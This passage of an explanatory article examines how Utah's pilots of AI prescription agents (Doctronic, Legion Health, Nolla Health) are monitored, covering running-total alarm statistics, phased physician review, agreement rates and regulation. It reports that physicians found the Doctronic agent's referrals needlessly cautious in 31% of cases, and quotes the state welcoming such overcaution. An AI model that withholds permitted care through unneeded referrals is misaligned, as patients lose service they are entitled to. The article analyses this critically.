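Suppose reviewers check 50 cases a week and keep a running total called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each week they add the number of errors they found and subtract 1, but never let the total fall below zero. An agent with a 1% error rate averages 0.5 errors per 50 cases, so its total tends to drop back to zero. At 3% the average is 1.5, and the total tends to climb. If the reviewers raise an alarm when the total reaches 3, weekly counts of 0, 2, 1, 2 and 2 errors give totals of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 and set off the alarm in the fifth week, although no week had more than two errors.

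| Rule for raising an alarm | Average wait if the error rate is 1% | Average wait if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in a week | 2.5 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| Three or more errors in one week | 72 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Running total reaches 3 | 183 weeks | 6 weeks |

If 1% is acceptable, the alarms in the middle column are false. The running total detects the worse agent almost as quickly as the three-errors-in-a-week rule, but gives a false alarm only about once in three and a half years.

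The calculation assumes independent cases, so reviewers should draw them from different patients. It also assumes that the agent stays the same, so the count should start again after each update. A company that updates its agent every month would then have only about 200 reviewed cases per version.

Pooling helps little with rare, serious errors. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewers who check 50 cases a week will find one about every 20 weeks. They can find more by also reading complaints and cases that involve risky drugs, but they should leave these out when they estimate the overall error rate.

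### Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions

Utah lets a state office suspend particular rules for a named company while the company tests an AI product. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot may last 12 months, with up to two extensions of a year each. The first clinical pilot went to Doctronic, whose agent renews existing prescriptions. The agent may not start a patient on a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

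The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, including metformin. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software then checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise, it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests before deciding.

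This check might have caught the invented patient's outdated metformin dose. If her doctor had sent the pharmacy a new prescription for 1,000 milligrams, Surescripts should show it. But if he had only told her to take one tablet a day instead of two, Surescripts would still list the old dose, and the agent would depend on her to mention the change.

The agreement set three phases of review. Physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, then every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reached the pharmacy. After that, they would review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. A language model would also judge every conversation. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often the agent and physicians agree, but sets no passing thresholds.

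With 192 drugs, 250 patients is an average of little more than one per drug, and most would probably have been taking the same few common drugs. The state later tightened the rule so that each group of medicines moves to phase two only after 250 prescriptions within that group. It also removed flecainide and butalbital from the list.

In a similar pilot by Legion Health, physicians must agree with the agent on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. An agent with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight, so this is a reasonably strict test of agreement.

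### What the first results show

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

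Because a physician checked every renewal during those months, the record cannot show how many incidents the agent would have caused alone.

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months of the pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has begun an independent review.

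| Agent's decision | Share of requests | Physician's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | Agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information in 9% |
| Pass to a physician | 28% | Agreed in 69% of cases and thought the agent too cautious in 31% |

A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of all cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This design biases the figure upward, because the second review could reverse the first physician's objections but not any of the first physician's approvals, which made up 91% of cases. A fairer check would also send a random sample of the approved renewals to a second physician.

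If the two pilots measure agreement the same way, Doctronic's 91% would be well below Legion's threshold. But a physician who asks for a recent laboratory result has not necessarily found an error, and two physicians would not always agree with each other.

Agreement is also a limited measure of safety. A physician who sees the agent's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it. And if the patient forgets to mention a drug, the agent and the physician may agree on the same wrong answer because they work from the same conversation. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The memorandum describes the advantages of access, then compares them with the information doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions.

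One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often it had been too cautious. The state, however, described overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome" in its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Tuning would change the agent under test, and an agent that makes fewer needless referrals usually also misses some necessary ones. The agreement counts cases toward each phase regardless of which version of the agent handled them. If Doctronic retuned its agent after the 200th prescription in a group of 250, only the last 50 would come from the version that went on to phase two.

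### What each stage of the acne pilot can detect

Nolla Health's pilot, announced in October 2026, goes further, because its agent diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions. It can prescribe only skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules, or *hard stops*, exclude minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and severe cases.

Accounts of the supervision differ. The table compares the account in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) with the state's description of such pilots in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

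| Stage | Bruce | Utah's office |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | A physician approves each one for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each one |
| Full review afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly, once agreement has reached 95% over hundreds of cases with no missed hard stop |
| Long-term sampling | Weekly | Monthly, at least 10% of cases |

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its final proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment.

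The following chance of seeing at least one error is based on Bruce's numbers and assumes one decision per patient and reviewers who miss nothing.

| True error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One weekly sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 78% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 5% |

The first stage will probably reveal a common fault and can stop it before it reaches a patient. The second is better at finding moderately rare faults, but by then the patient may already have the cream. Sampling can show whether a known error rate is rising, if reviewers pool results from several weeks. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 could easily go undetected in all the early reviews. Even after 500 cases without an error, the rule of three means the rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

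All these figures concern errors visible at the time of the decision. Acne creams often need two or three months to work, so a physician could approve the first 100 prescriptions before anyone knows whether they helped. A patient may also correctly pass the hard stop at sign-up, then become pregnant after starting tretinoin, which doctors generally advise against in pregnancy. To catch this, the agent has to ask about pregnancy again, and reviewers have to follow the same patients over time instead of only sampling new decisions.

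Renewals raise the same issue. Doctronic's other founder told Fierce Healthcare that many patients soon return for a second or third prescription. A pilot could complete its first 1,250 patients without following any of them for a year. Doctronic's agreement provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes, but its initial term is only 12 months.

The state has a clear stopping rule for pilots like Nolla's. The company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, which pauses the autonomous pathway and returns every case to human review. Companies also file monthly safety summaries, and outside auditors examine de-identified records of the agent's decisions. Under Doctronic's agreement, however, the company has to report only harm "of which Participant becomes aware", so a hospital admission may go unreported if the patient doesn't report it through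 the app.

### What American and European regulators require

The US FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. A company normally needs a new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid this by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A plan could cover retraining on new data, but it might not cover an unexpected update by the model's supplier.

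Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must generally report a death or serious injury within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed to it. How to measure everyday accuracy is less settled. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 recommends plans for monitoring AI devices, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure their performance in real use.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. They must report deaths within 10 days and most other serious incidents within 15. The EU's AI Act also requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems, which include medical AI that needs outside certification. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date for such devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to a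 year.

Many health agents fall outside these rules because both systems depend largely on how the company intends its product to be used. General chatbots are usually not covered, even though people ask them about symptoms and doses, and neither are many apps for fitness, sleep and general wellness. American law also exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis of its recommendations themselves, but this exemption doesn't apply to agents that advise patients directly. Once the invented patient's app told her what dose of metformin to take, its maker would find it hard to describe the app as a wellness product, but might still present it as general information.

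The FDA's authority over Utah's pilots is disputed. States regulate the practice of medicine, and Doctronic's executives consider their agent part of it, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Some experts quoted there think the agent falls under the FDA's authority. The executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) adds that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Utah's waiver does not change federal law, but for now the contracts with the state are the main source of specific monitoring duties for these agents.

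### Staged release or long trials

Supporters of staged release can point out that if a company replaces its model every few months, the results of a two-year trial describe an agent that nobody uses any more. A staged release tests the current agent on real patients, with the closest supervision at the start. Delay can also harm patients, because those who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an agent that asks about side effects every time might be an improvement.

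Physicians' organisations doubt that renewals are so simple. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after the state had signed the agreement, asked the state in April to suspend it. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that a refill request may be the time to notice a worsening condition, and objected to renewals without a physician's review at the time. The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every decision and that the agent would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase. That was a good answer about phase one, but the board was mainly concerned about the later phases.

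The legal scholar Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received. Ambitions for these systems can grow quickly. Three newer pilots that Utah approved in October could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

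Staged release is a sound way to find frequent errors before they reach many people. For a narrow task with mild, reversible risks, such as prescribing a low-risk acne cream, it may provide enough evidence to proceed. It cannot replace a trial for finding out whether patients end up healthier, because it has no comparison group and includes too few patients. Showing that an agent reduces yearly hospital admissions from 5% to 4% would take about 13,400 patients split into two equal groups, more than ten times as many as in the first two phases of Doctronic's original plan.

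A state or health system could combine the two approaches when it expands access to the agent. It could randomly choose which patients get the agent first and follow everyone through their medical records for a year or more. Each update would still have to pass the regression tests, and the researchers would record which version each patient used. The trial would measure the effect of the service patients actually receive, including its software changes, but it might not have enough patients to judge any single version.
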